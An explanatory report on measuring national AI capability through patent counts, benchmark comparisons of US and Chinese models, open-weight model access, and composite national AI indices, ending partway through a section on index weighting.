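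Patent offices usually publish an application about 18 months after filing, so one filed in December 2026 would appear around June 2028. Grants often take longer. Applicants can ask for earlier publication, and many Chinese applicants do, which may make China's newest figures more complete than other countries'.

Analysts also assign patents to countries in different ways. Suppose Samsung engineers living in California invent something and Samsung files first at the US patent office. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, would count the invention as American because Samsung filed there first (ETO's *Documentation*). The US government's science statisticians would also count it as American, because they go by where the inventors live (NCSES's *International priority patent families granted, by technology and selected country or economy* (2026)). But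 it would be South Korean under the method Schmid developed for the US Defense Department, which goes by the owner (*An Open-Source Method for Assessing National Scientific and Technological Standing*).

### Identifying an AI patent

No patent office marks every AI invention as AI, so analysts have to identify them. They can use the technical classification codes that offices give each patent, but an AI system for steering a wind turbine may carry only codes for turbines. They can search for keywords such as "neural network", but applicants may use other terms. They can also train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to recognize AI patents.

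Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring artificial intelligence*, compared four methods on US patents from 1990 to 2019.

| Method | AI patents found | Trend in the later years |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 54,000 | Growth speeding up |
| WIPO's classification method | 159,000 | Growth speeding up |
| Citations of scientific research on AI | 178,000 | Slowdown |
| The US patent office's trained classifier | 595,000 | Slowdown |

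The largest of the four totals is 11 times the smallest, and the methods give conflicting results on whether AI invention was speeding up. Together they identified 732,000 patents, but only about 10,000 of these, or 1.37 percent, appear in all four sets. That percentage somewhat overstates the disagreement, because the keyword list has only 54,000 patents, which limited the possible overlap to about 7 percent. Roughly a fifth of the keyword patents appear in all three of the other sets.

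Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, report that only 40.5 percent of the patents that the US patent office's classifier flags as AI are really about AI (its precision), and that it finds only 37.5 percent of the true AI patents (its recall). Their own classifier, a language model trained on patent texts, has 97.0 percent precision and 91.3 percent recall. They trained and tested it on different patents from the same labelled collection, so it may do less well on borderline cases that the collection leaves out.

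Oddly, a bad classifier can still produce a good total:

patents flagged = true AI patents × (recall ÷ precision)

For the patent office's classifier, the ratio is 37.5 ÷ 40.5, or 0.93. If those rates held for all patents, its total count would be 93 percent of the correct number, because its false alarms nearly cancel out the patents it misses. The new classifier's count would be 94 percent of the correct number. Better classification mainly improves the details, such as which companies and technologies look strong.

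Country shares also depend on the method. Fang and colleagues count 183,302 AI patents granted in China in 2023 and 48,197 in the United States, a ratio of 3.8 to 1, according to Stanford SCCEI's summary of their paper, *China Leads the World in AI Patents*. The AI Index's ratio for 2024 is 6.2 to 1, and its total for the whole world that year is smaller than Fang and colleagues' figure for China alone. One year's growth can't explain such a gap. Part of the difference in ratios may arise because Fang and colleagues count every AI patent the US office grants toward the US total, including those owned by foreign companies such as Samsung.

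### The latest totals

| | World | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent applications in all fields, 2025 | 3.9 million | 1.9 million | 489,766 |
| AI patents granted, 2024 | About 131,000 | About 98,000 | About 15,900 |
| AI patents granted per 100,000 people, 2024 | About 1.6 | 7.0 | 4.7 |

The first row comes from WIPO's annual indicators, as reported in Xinhua's *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026). The other two rows are from the AI Index. (Its text puts the US total at 15,290, but its chart and percentages fit 15,920, so someone probably swapped two digits.)

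South Korea has the most granted AI patents per person, at 14.3 per 100,000 people. Luxembourg is second with 12.3, but its population is so small that this is only about 80 patents.

WIPO counted more than 435,000 AI patent families published in 2025, over three times the AI Index's number, partly because WIPO includes applications that no office has granted yet. About 8.7 percent of these families concern generative AI. The number of generative AI families doubled in a year, from 18,862 to 37,808, and inventors in China produced about three-quarters of the two-year total.

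One company's filings can change a country's rank. Japan went from 398 generative AI patent families in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025, overtaking South Korea for third place. Nearly 3,000 of those families belong to the investment and telecoms group SoftBank, which filed virtually all of its families in 2023. Without SoftBank, Japan would have had fewer than 900. In core AI technology, a different category, South Korea is third and Japan fourth, according to 凤凰网科技's *外媒：中国专利申请量领先全球 AI等核心专利位居第一* (2026), which summarizes a Nikkei Asia report.

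### From patents to capability

Someone who uses these totals to rank countries in AI relies on an argument like this:

1. Inventors patent what they invent.
2. Patents are of similar worth.
3. Progress in AI takes a form that inventors can patent.
4. Therefore the country with the most AI patents is the most capable in AI.

Each premise is partly true, but none is reliable enough to support a ranking.

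#### Chinese filing subsidies

Subsidies weaken the first premise, because they give people a reason to file even when they have invented little. For years Chinese local governments paid applicants to file patents. In January 2021 the national patent office told these governments to stop paying for applications by the end of June and to phase out payments for granted patents by 2025.

Applications by Chinese inventors in all fields rose from around 1.5 million in 2021 to 1.9 million in 2025, whereas they should have fallen if subsidies had been the main reason for China's lead. China's generative AI patent families grew by 64 percent a year between 2023 and 2025. Grants of utility models, a cheaper kind of Chinese patent that gets much less scrutiny, did fall by about a third between 2021 and 2023, but stricter checks probably contributed. Serious AI counts usually exclude utility models.

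Subsidies may well have inflated the older figures, but they can't explain most of the recent growth. Other incentives remain, because patents, like software copyright certificates, can help a Chinese company qualify for a lower tax rate, and many universities reward staff for patents.

#### Families filed abroad

The second premise, that patents are of similar worth, is the weakest. A common test of a patent's worth is whether its owner paid to file in more than one jurisdiction. WIPO calls a group of such filings for the same invention an international patent family. In 2025, 3,297 generative AI patent families were international, about 9 percent of all families in the field, down from about 14 percent in 2023. WIPO attributes the low share partly to Chinese applicants, who file most of their patents only at home.

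An invented example shows how much this can matter.

| | Applications | Families | International families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 10,800 | 10,000 | 400 |
| Country B | 4,400 | 2,000 | 800 |
| Country C | 4,800 | 1,200 | 900 |

Country A's inventors file 4 percent of their inventions abroad, Country B's 40 percent and Country C's 75 percent. Country A ranks first by applications, with more than twice as many as Country C, but last by international families, where Country C ranks first. Country C is ahead of Country B by applications but behind it by all families, because it files each invention in more places. A small increase in the share of inventions Country A files abroad, from 4 percent to just over 9 percent, would put it first on all three measures.

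WIPO doesn't say how many of the 3,297 real international families came from each country, but it does report that American inventors had about 4,380 generative AI families in 2025. If more than 38 percent of those were international, the United States would have over half the world total and would rank first, leaving aside inventions shared between countries. A share that high seems plausible for companies that sell worldwide.

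Filing abroad is an imperfect measure of an invention's value, because it also depends on where the owner does business. State Grid, China's giant electricity company, has 1,144 generative AI patent families. It has little reason to file in Germany for a method of predicting faults in Chinese power lines, however good the method is. Many of the families counted are also recent, and their owners may still file abroad.

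China had 2.36 million "high-value" patents in June 2026, but this category doesn't help identify valuable AI patents, because a patent can qualify simply for being about AI. Inventions filed in several countries qualify, as do patents that owners keep for more than ten years. According to Xinhua's *중 차세대 IT 분야, 전체 유효 발명특허의 16.5% 차지* (2026), patents in strategic industries also qualify, and these industries include next-generation information technology.

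#### Citations

Citations are another test of a patent's value, since later patents cite the earlier ones they build on. American patents received 51.9 percent of all citations of AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, and Chinese patents received 29.8 percent. About 19 percent of American AI patents still have no citations ten years after publication, compared with 44 percent of Chinese ones.

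Stanford HAI contrasts the United States' share of citations with its 12.1 percent share of grants. This exaggerates the difference, because the citations cover 15 years and the grants only one. In 2015 the United States had 42.8 percent of the grants, and those older patents have had longer to collect citations. American applicants also have a legal duty to disclose relevant earlier work they know about. Since inventors everywhere mostly cite patents from their own country, this duty probably raises the American total.

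The evidence on patent citations between the United States and China conflicts. The AI Index reports that American filings cite Chinese patents often and that Chinese filings cite American ones far less. Fang and colleagues found that Chinese AI inventors cite American patents more intensively than Americans cite Chinese ones. The two sources may measure different things, such as total citations and citation rates. Until someone reconciles their findings, cross-border citations are poor evidence of which country leads.

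The share of patents that are never cited is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how many patents a country has. It suggests that the average American AI patent has had more influence, though differences in citation rules account for some of the gap.

#### What frontier developers patent

The third premise fails most clearly for frontier models. These models depend on choices about data, months of trial and error, and a lot of computing power. A company can keep most of this secret, and much of it would be hard to patent.

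| Company | Generative AI families, 2014–2025 |
|---|---|
| SoftBank | 2,985 |
| Tencent | 2,702 |
| Ping An | 2,240 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 1,083 |
| Microsoft | 865 |
| Samsung | 777 |
| OpenAI | 35 filings |

Samsung has 22 times as many patent families as OpenAI, but it doesn't make better models. Neither Anthropic nor DeepSeek is among the 25 largest owners, although 349 families would have been enough to make the list. WIPO notes that OpenAI's patents cover product features such as text editing and code generation rather than the basic design of its models. WIPO thinks OpenAI relies mainly on trade secrets and speed.

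Google is an exception, with both a frontier laboratory and more than a thousand patent families. But its patents don't confine the underlying ability to one company or country. Google holds a US patent on the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and laboratories across the United States and China have built their models on that design.

### The case for patent data

There is still a good case for using patent data, because the records are public and detailed and cover a longer period than any language model benchmark. Fang and colleagues analysed about 7.7 million US patents going back to 1976 and 5.4 million Chinese ones from 2010 onwards. They found that between 2014 and 2023, AI's share of all patents rose from 3 percent to about 20 percent in China and from 15 percent to about 20 percent in the United States.

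Defenders also have good evidence that Chinese AI patents have some value. Fang and colleagues measured how much a listed company's share price moved, relative to the market, when the company received a patent. AI patents brought larger gains than other patents in both China and the United States. But the study compares Chinese AI patents with other Chinese patents, so it doesn't show that they are as valuable as American ones. Stanford SCCEI goes too far in saying that the premium extends to patents held by Chinese universities, because universities have no share price.

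Another reply is to adjust the counts for quality. Schmid does this using family size, the number of countries in which the owner has filed a patent:

adjusted count = patents × (country's average family size ÷ world average family size)

For most years between 2000 and 2018, this adjustment raised the American count of AI patents and lowered the Chinese one. But if each invention counts once, multiplying the number of inventions by their average family size only gives the total number of applications. In the invented example, the adjusted ranking would be Country A, Country C, Country B, the same as in the first column. A country with a huge number of domestic patents can therefore still come first. Counting only international families is a much stricter test.

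The best argument for patents is that they cover industrial AI, which benchmarks mostly miss. Denmark's AI patents, for example, are concentrated in energy and wind power. State Grid's many patents show that Chinese engineers are applying generative AI to electricity networks, and Bosch's 368 patent families show a German industrial company doing similar work in its own fields.

Patents are therefore good evidence of how broadly a country's firms were applying AI a few years ago, and in which directions. The delay is visible in WIPO's data. In 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, there were 2,370 new patent families on generative adversarial networks, an older method used mainly for images, and 881 on large language models. By 2025, language model families outnumbered those on generative adversarial networks by about 14,100 to 5,245. Patents on AI agents were only starting to appear in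 2025, with Google and Nvidia among the first to file, so most agent inventions from 2026 won't show up in the counts until 2027 or 2028.

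## Benchmark results for frontier and widely used models

Benchmarks test finished models directly, by giving them a fixed set of tasks and grading the results. American models score higher than Chinese ones, but 2026 estimates of the gap ranged from two to nine months, or from 3 percent to 18 points. The estimates differ mainly because evaluators used different tests and expressed the gap in different ways.

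### How a model gets its score

An evaluator chooses the tasks, the prompt, the tools the model can use and how much text it can generate before answering. These settings can change the result. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, ran mathematics tests on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 with a prompt from its developer, Z.ai. Without that prompt, scores were 5 to 10 percent lower, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

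A program can grade mathematics answers against a key, but grading other work takes judgement. FrontierCode 2.0, a private coding test, has 132 tasks from open-source projects. It grades a model's change by whether the project's maintainers would accept it, and a change that fails any essential check scores zero (杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*).

Many published scores are averages of several tests. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, combines nine tests in version 5 of its Intelligence Index, giving equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability.

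Evaluators' published margins of error usually cover chance but not their own choices about how to run a test. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 percent, plus or minus 0.9, on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. In a joint test two weeks later, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) scored the same model at 24 percent.

A country's score is the score of its best model. If China's best model scores 47 and Chinese firms release fifty chatbots that score 20, China's average falls but the hardest task a Chinese model can do stays the same. The number of filed models is therefore a poor measure of the frontier.

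A maximum also moves in jumps. One release can halve the gap, and a rival's release a month later can reopen it, so the gap measured on any one date depends partly on who released a model last.

### Score gaps and capability lags

Analysts express the gap between two countries as a difference in score or as a capability lag in months. The two measures can move differently.

Suppose all the tasks in a test are equally hard, and the best American model's odds of solving a task triple every six months. (Odds of 3 to 1 mean three successes for every failure.) Suppose also that China's best model follows the same path six months behind.

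| Month | American model | Chinese model | Score gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25 points | 6 months |
| 6 | 75% | 50% | 25 points | 6 months |
| 12 | 90% | 75% | 15 points | 6 months |
| 18 | 96% | 90% | 6 points | 6 months |
| 24 | 99% | 96% | 2 points | 6 months |

The score gap nearly disappears because the American model can already do nearly all of the test's tasks. China hasn't caught up, since its model still makes about three times as many mistakes.

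Real results look similar. CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC (school mathematics) | 96% | 96% | 0 points |
| OTIS-AIME (school mathematics) | 100% | 97% | 3 points |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 90% | 6 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% | 33 points |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 44% | 34 points |

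An analyst who used only the mathematics tests would call the two countries equal.

To avoid this problem, CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together:

probability of success = σ(ability − difficulty)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. With this formula, tasks that every model solves have little effect on the comparison. On CAISI's scale, 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro should succeed about 7 percent of the time.

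An analyst can measure the lag by finding the date when an American model first reached the Chinese model's level. Dividing the score gap by the usual rate of progress is quicker but less reliable. Since September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, an 8-point gap would mean a lag of about seven months. But when Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points between open-weight and closed models in early 2026, the average lag was only four months. One likely reason is that the best score rises in jumps. The first closed model to match an open one usually scores well above it, which adds to the score gap but not to the lag.

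### The newest estimates for the United States and China

One of the two most discussed figures in early 2026 was an average lag of seven months since 2023 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI found that the lag had ranged from four to 14 months.

The other, Stanford's figure of 2.7 percent for March 2026, comes from a ranking in which users compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. The percentage is almost meaningless because the ratings in such rankings have no natural zero. If the leader has a rating of about 1,500, a 2.7 percent lead is 40 points, which means users prefer its answer about 56 times in 100. Subtracting 1,000 from every rating would leave users' preferences the same but increase the lead to 8 percent.

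The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) contrasts the 2.7 percent gap with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in 2023. The 2023 figures appear to be differences in the share of correct answers on exam-style tests, so they can't be compared with the 2.7 percent, which is a percentage of a preference rating.

Later estimates conflict even more. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put the gap at 15 percent early in the year, 9 percent in May and about 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Artificial Analysis put it at 12 points on 27 October. By 8 December the gap was 18 points, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 65 and China's best model, MiniMax-M4, on 47, and no Chinese model was in the top ten (Huxiu, *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？*, 2026).

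Huxiu compares the 18-point gap with one of 4 points in January, but Artificial Analysis changed its test in between. The gap was 3 points on the old version in October, close to Bloomberg's figure. Switching to version 5 raised it to 12 without any new model, so about 9 points of the increase came from the test. The other 6 came from new models, which raised the best American score by 7 points in six weeks and the best Chinese score by 1.

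CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, to be about eight months behind the frontier. It also found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed like GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. CAISI is part of a government that is competing with China, so its findings call for some caution, but it chose its tests before seeing the results. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that the UK's AISI found leading open-weight models to be four to seven months behind in cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

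| Source | Period | Kind of test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to early 2026 | Many benchmarks | 7 months on average |
| Stanford | March 2026 | Users' preferences | 2.7% |
| CAISI | April 2026 | Public and private | 8 months |
| CAISI | June 2026 | Public and private | 6 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | After September 2026 | General ranking | About 3% |
| Artificial Analysis | October 2026 | 60% private | 12 points |
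| Huxiu | December 2026 | 60% private | 18 points |

Other estimates of the lag vary by source. DeepSeek's own technical paper put V4 three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Zhang Yaqin, a Tsinghua University dean quoted by China Daily, puts the lag at two to three months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggested in late November that it could grow to nine months.

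Evaluations that include private tests deserve the most weight on a question about hard tasks. They support an estimate that the lag was roughly six to nine months in December 2026, probably longer than in the summer. The upper end is less certain because the 18-point gap has not been converted into months. Doing so would require version 5 scores for older American models, which would show when the first of them reached 47.

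### Unreleased models

These comparisons mostly cover publicly available models, but developers may have stronger ones. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 with restricted access, and released its first public model of that class, Claude Fable 5, in June. In CAISI's ExploitBench results, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent, GPT-5.5 scored 41 percent and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent. Including Mythos Preview nearly doubles the American lead.

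CAISI also tested the American models with some safeguards switched off to measure their maximum capability. Ordinary customers get less help with the tasks those safeguards restrict. Chinese developers may hold back models too, so outsiders can't tell whether the gap between the best unreleased models is larger or smaller than the gap between released ones.

### Test material and rivals' outputs

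If a developer trains a model on a test's questions, the score partly measures what the model remembers. Developers can also report only the tests on which their models do well. DeepSeek's V4 looked about two months behind on the benchmarks the company chose to publish, but was eight months behind on CAISI's.

Two software benchmarks show why private questions matter. GPT-5.5 leads the Chinese model GLM-5.2 by 6 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified but by 36 on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. Training on public questions could explain the larger gap, though PortBench also includes different tasks. The pattern is not limited to Chinese models. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public benchmark but trails it by 17 on the private one.

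The jump from 3 to 12 points at Artificial Analysis is similarly ambiguous. Version 5 raised the weight of private tests from 45 to 60 percent and also gave more weight to long tasks that a model completes on its own. The change may have exposed either memorized answers or a real weakness in long tasks, or both.

A model can also learn from a rival's answers, a method known as distillation. The policy researcher Lennart Heim expects the gap between American and Chinese models would be bigger without it, according to *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026). A White House adviser has accused Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, of distilling Anthropic's models, and Kimi K3's poor results on cyber tests support the accusation, according to The Decoder. The argument is plausible if American models refuse to write cyberattacks, because a rival model could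 then learn little about them from the answers. But GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, is only about four months behind in cyber tasks and six months behind overall, so not all Chinese models are especially weak in cyber.

Ability gained through distillation is as useful to a hospital as ability developed independently. Its origin matters for forecasting, though, because a developer that depends on distillation can't easily overtake its source and may fall behind if the source cuts it off. Huxiu reports that American developers are now blocking distillation and encrypting some outputs.

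### Language, task and cost

The size of the gap also depends on the kind of work. On FrontierCode 2.0, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28 percent, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 25.7 percent, although it was 18 points behind Gemini on the whole index. On a test of independent scientific research, DeepSeek's model scored 13 percent, against 63 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. An index based only on one of these tests would give very different results from an index based only on the other.

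Benchmark results also depend on the language tested. Yu Xiaohui, the former head of a Chinese state research institute, told China Daily that Chinese models can have an advantage in Chinese-language tasks but are weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use. Artificial Analysis reports performance across 16 languages separately from its main index, so a model could improve greatly in Swahili without raising its index score.

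A benchmark score also doesn't measure what each answer costs. Developers usually charge by the token, a short piece of text, so a model that writes more tokens can cost more per task even if its price per token is lower. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 used 43,000 output tokens per task, up from 26,000 for the previous version.

In July 2026, Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task and scored within three points of Claude Fable 5, which cost $2.75. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored even closer to Claude Fable 5 and cost $1.04, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). By December, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01 per task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08. Huxiu concludes that China's cost advantage has almost gone. That may be true near the top of the ranking, but Huxiu's main example is one unusually expensive model, and many customers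 choose smaller models.

### Consistency

An average score doesn't show how predictable a model is. Suppose two models each score 90 percent on a test. One always fails the same tenth of the tasks, while the other fails any task one time in ten. Users can learn which tasks not to give the first model, but they can't tell when the second will fail.

AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions, failed roughly one in three attempts on structured benchmarks in 2025, according to Stanford HAI.

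Even a small error rate matters when a job has many steps. A model with an independent 97 percent chance of success at each step would finish a five-step job 86 percent of the time and a twenty-step job 54 percent of the time. Real errors aren't fully independent, and a model can sometimes correct its own mistakes, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Countries whose best models can do the same things can also differ in how consistently those models succeed. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and CAISI gave models ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 completed the attack once, while the two best American models completed it six and seven times. There is therefore no gap in whether each country has a model that can complete the attack, but there is a six- or sevenfold gap in how often it succeeds.

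### Running another country's model

A country without a frontier developer can still run a strong model within days. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, which take about 744 gigabytes at one byte each. A single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has about 1,100 gigabytes of memory, so it can hold the whole model. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on cloud servers.

Open-weight models therefore set a minimum capability that almost any government or company can reach. Developers can't take back downloaded copies, so this capability is more secure than access to a foreign service.

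But the shared minimum, set by the best models that anyone can download, is lower than China's best. On 27 October the top American model scored 58, the top Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, and the best downloadable models scored 32. Moonshot hadn't yet published Kimi's weights, so a country that relied on downloadable models was 26 points behind the frontier rather than 12. Moonshot planned to release the weights by 4 November, which would be a short delay, but a developer can wait longer or stop publishing.

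The strongest models available for download are also mostly Chinese. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that in mid-October the best American open-weight model, from Nvidia, scored only 26 on the index. A country that wants to avoid depending on American cloud companies may instead depend on Chinese laboratories for its next upgrade.

#### Australia

Australia has no developer of frontier models, as a speaker from Artificial Analysis points out in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*. But an Australian hospital can run the same open-weight model as a Chinese hospital and keep its patients' records on its own machines.

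Australia lacks the ability to make the next model. Downloaded weights don't include the training data, the failed experiments or the engineers who learned from them. Australian firms can fine-tune a model for local work, but if its developer stopped releasing new versions, they would have to train a successor from scratch or keep using an ageing one. They also need enough chips to serve many users, since a national health service would need more than the one server that is enough for a test. Finally, they have to provide their own security, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

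#### France

The French developer Mistral released Medium 3 in May 2025. The model scored 134.9 on the ECI, a level that an OpenAI model had passed about eight months earlier. China's DeepSeek-R1, which anyone could download, had scored 139.3 in January 2025. French users therefore gained no performance advantage from having a model made in France.

Judged by development, France gained a lot. It has a team that has trained a large model and could train another if foreign supply stopped. The same model is therefore weak evidence about what French firms can use and good evidence about what French engineers can build. (These scores are more than a year old and don't show Mistral's present position.)

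#### The United Kingdom

Britain shared the lead with the United States in late 2025 if models are assigned to countries by the developer's location, but it had no frontier model if they are assigned by the parent company's nationality. Epoch AI says that the United States developed every frontier model since 2023, but its data list Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, under both the United States and Britain. DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in November 2025, slightly above the 152.0 that GPT-5.2 scored a month later.

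Britain's AISI also tests leading American models with safeguards switched off, access it could not get by downloading a model. Its officials can therefore learn what attackers may soon be able to do before an open-weight model reaches the same level. The arrangement gives Britain knowledge but not control, because American companies decide which models it sees.

### When the best model matters

Having the best model matters most where being first is very valuable or where weaker models fail. Both are true of attacks on software. On ExploitBench's 41 tasks, the best models took full control of the target in 20 on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Someone who defends a bank with the weaker model can miss flaws that an attacker finds with a stronger one. Independent scientific research is similar, at least while the best model solves 63 percent of test tasks and a leading open model solves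 13 percent.

Having the best model matters much less for routine work. Stanford HAI reports that on some tests of tax, mortgage, finance and legal work, the top 15 models scored within as little as 3 percentage points of each other. A tax office choosing among them should care more about cost, consistency and where its data go.

| Purpose | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Finding software flaws, doing new research | Best model the user can get, including restricted ones |
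| Translation, transcription, routine forms | Cost and consistency of widely used models |
| Work with secret or personal data | Best model the user can run on its own machines |
| Judging a country's ability to develop AI | Best model its own laboratories have trained |

Usage data support the distinction between frontier and widely used models. In the 30 days to early October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on the marketplace OpenRouter, with about 85 trillion tokens, and GLM 5.3 Flash was third. Neither was near the top of the performance rankings. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical of all users, but many choose not to use a stronger model even though they could switch to one in minutes.

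However, the two groups of tasks keep changing. On hard tests, the gap between open and closed models has widened since July, when Srinivas Padmanabhuni, an Indian technology executive quoted by NDTV, predicted that it would soon vanish. But a borrowing country only needs open models to become good enough for a given job, even if the gap remains. They are also becoming good enough for harmful jobs. Before Kimi K3, only closed models had completed the simulated network attack, but by August anyone with enough chips could run a model that sometimes completes it.

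## National AI rankings and their weights

Composite indices mostly put the United States at or near the top, but their rankings of other countries vary widely. India is third in Stanford University's latest ranking and below 16th in the Global AI Index. Much of the variation comes from how publishers choose, rescale and weight their indicators.

### Building an index

Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool is a good example of the usual procedure, because Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, published every formula and weight. Their edition compares 36 countries in five steps:

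1. Choose indicators. The team chose 42 and sorted them into eight groups, or pillars. They wanted to include the share of businesses that use AI, but the available surveys cover too few countries.
2. Fill gaps. A country with no figure for an indicator gets the median of all the countries.
3. Rescale. The lowest country on each indicator gets 0 and the highest gets 100.
4. Weight. Four senior team members each proposed weights from 0 to 10, and the team used the medians.
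5. Add. Each pillar's score is the weighted average of its indicators, and the final score is the weighted average of the pillars.

The third step uses this formula:

score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

When an index scales an indicator from 0 for the lowest country to 100 for the highest, every other country's score depends on the leader's value. In 2023, private investment in AI was $67.2 billion in the United States and $7.8 billion in China. If the lowest country had almost none, China would score about 12. If American investment then doubled, China's score would fall to about 6, even though Chinese investment had not changed.

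The weights reflect data quality as well as importance. The team considered education relatively important but gave it a low weight because its data favour English-speaking countries. They also lowered infrastructure's weight because they had no figures on data centres, so its 17 percent share of the total is not an estimate of how much infrastructure matters.

### Three rankings

#### Stanford

An indicator's share of the final score is its share of the pillar multiplied by the pillar's share of the total. AI patents, for example, make up 11.4 percent of a pillar worth 28.6 percent, or 3.3 percent of the total. The same calculation gives these shares for the 2023 ranking:

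| Indicators | Share of final score |
|---|---|
| Number and speed of supercomputers | 12.1% |
| Research papers and their citations | 11.8% |
| Social media discussion of AI | 5.7% |
| Internet speed | 5.1% |
| Notable AI models | 3.7% |
| AI patents granted | 3.3% |
| Semiconductor exports | 0% |

A country would raise its score more by going from the slowest internet of the 36 countries to the fastest than by going from the fewest notable models to the American total of 61, which is hard to defend in a measure of AI strength.

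Semiconductor exports, the only trade indicator, would have made up 4.6 percent, but no country had data for 2023, so its weight went to the other infrastructure indicators. The indicator is also badly chosen, because its description matches HS heading 8541, which covers diodes, transistors and solar cells but not processors.

The top ten for 2023 were the United States, China, the United Kingdom, India, the United Arab Emirates, France, South Korea, Germany, Japan and Singapore. Japan, which leads the trade-based complexity index, was ninth.

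The next edition, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025), added data for 2024 and cut some indicators. The United States scored 78.60, China 36.95, India 21.59 and South Korea 17.24, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*. The United Kingdom was fifth with 16.64.

Daily Excelsior's *India ranks 3rd in Stanford University Global AI Vibrancy tool* (2025) reported that India had risen from seventh place in 2023 to third, and that Britain had climbed from sixth to fifth. But the earlier edition of the tool had ranked India fourth and Britain third for 2023, so the revision lowered both countries' 2023 ranks by three places. Anyone tracking a country over time should therefore take all the years from a single edition. Stanford HAI plans another update by the end of 2026.

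#### The Global AI Index

Tortoise Media, a British news company, created the Global AI Index, which The Observer now publishes. The latest edition ranks 93 countries on 108 indicators from 24 sources, according to Taiwan News. The index's three pillars are implementation (talent, infrastructure and the operating environment), innovation (research and development) and investment (the commercial ecosystem and government strategy). Computing power falls under infrastructure, patents and models fall under innovation, and trade has no category of its own.

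The top ten are the United States, China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, South Korea, France, Israel, Canada, Germany and the United Arab Emirates.

Each country's total in the index is a weighted sum. Puerta Pereira, in *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, criticizes the index for using fixed weights and many indicators that aren't specific to AI. Fattorini and colleagues also note that its data aren't public, so outsiders can't recalculate the ranking with their own weights.

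#### Oxford Insights

Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, produces the Government AI Readiness Index. Until 2024 the index measured how ready governments were to use AI in public services. Its roughly 40 indicators included supercomputers and trade in information technology per person, but not patents or AI models.

Oxford Insights weighted pillars equally, dimensions equally within each pillar, and indicators equally within each dimension, so individual indicators had different weights in the total score. One of the three pillars had four dimensions, and having a national AI strategy was the only indicator in one of them, so it made up 1/12 of the total, or 8.3 percent. Supercomputers shared a dimension with four other indicators and made up only 2.2 percent. Publishing a strategy could therefore raise a country's score almost four times as much as going from last to first in supercomputers.

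The 2025 index measures how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public, a change from earlier editions, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Government AI Readiness Index 2025*. It has 69 indicators in six pillars, including one for AI infrastructure and one for development and diffusion. The United States came first, followed by the United Kingdom, France, the Netherlands, Germany and China (Nasha Niva's *Worst in Europe. Belarus among outsiders in the global AI ranking*). China had been 23rd a year earlier. Most of that rise probably comes from the new method, since better governance alone wouldn't move a country up 17 places in a year.

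### Weights and averages

Suppose an index has only two indicators, patents and chips, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The countries and scores are invented.

| | Patents | Chips | Sum, 60/40 | Sum, 40/60 | Sum, 50/50 | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
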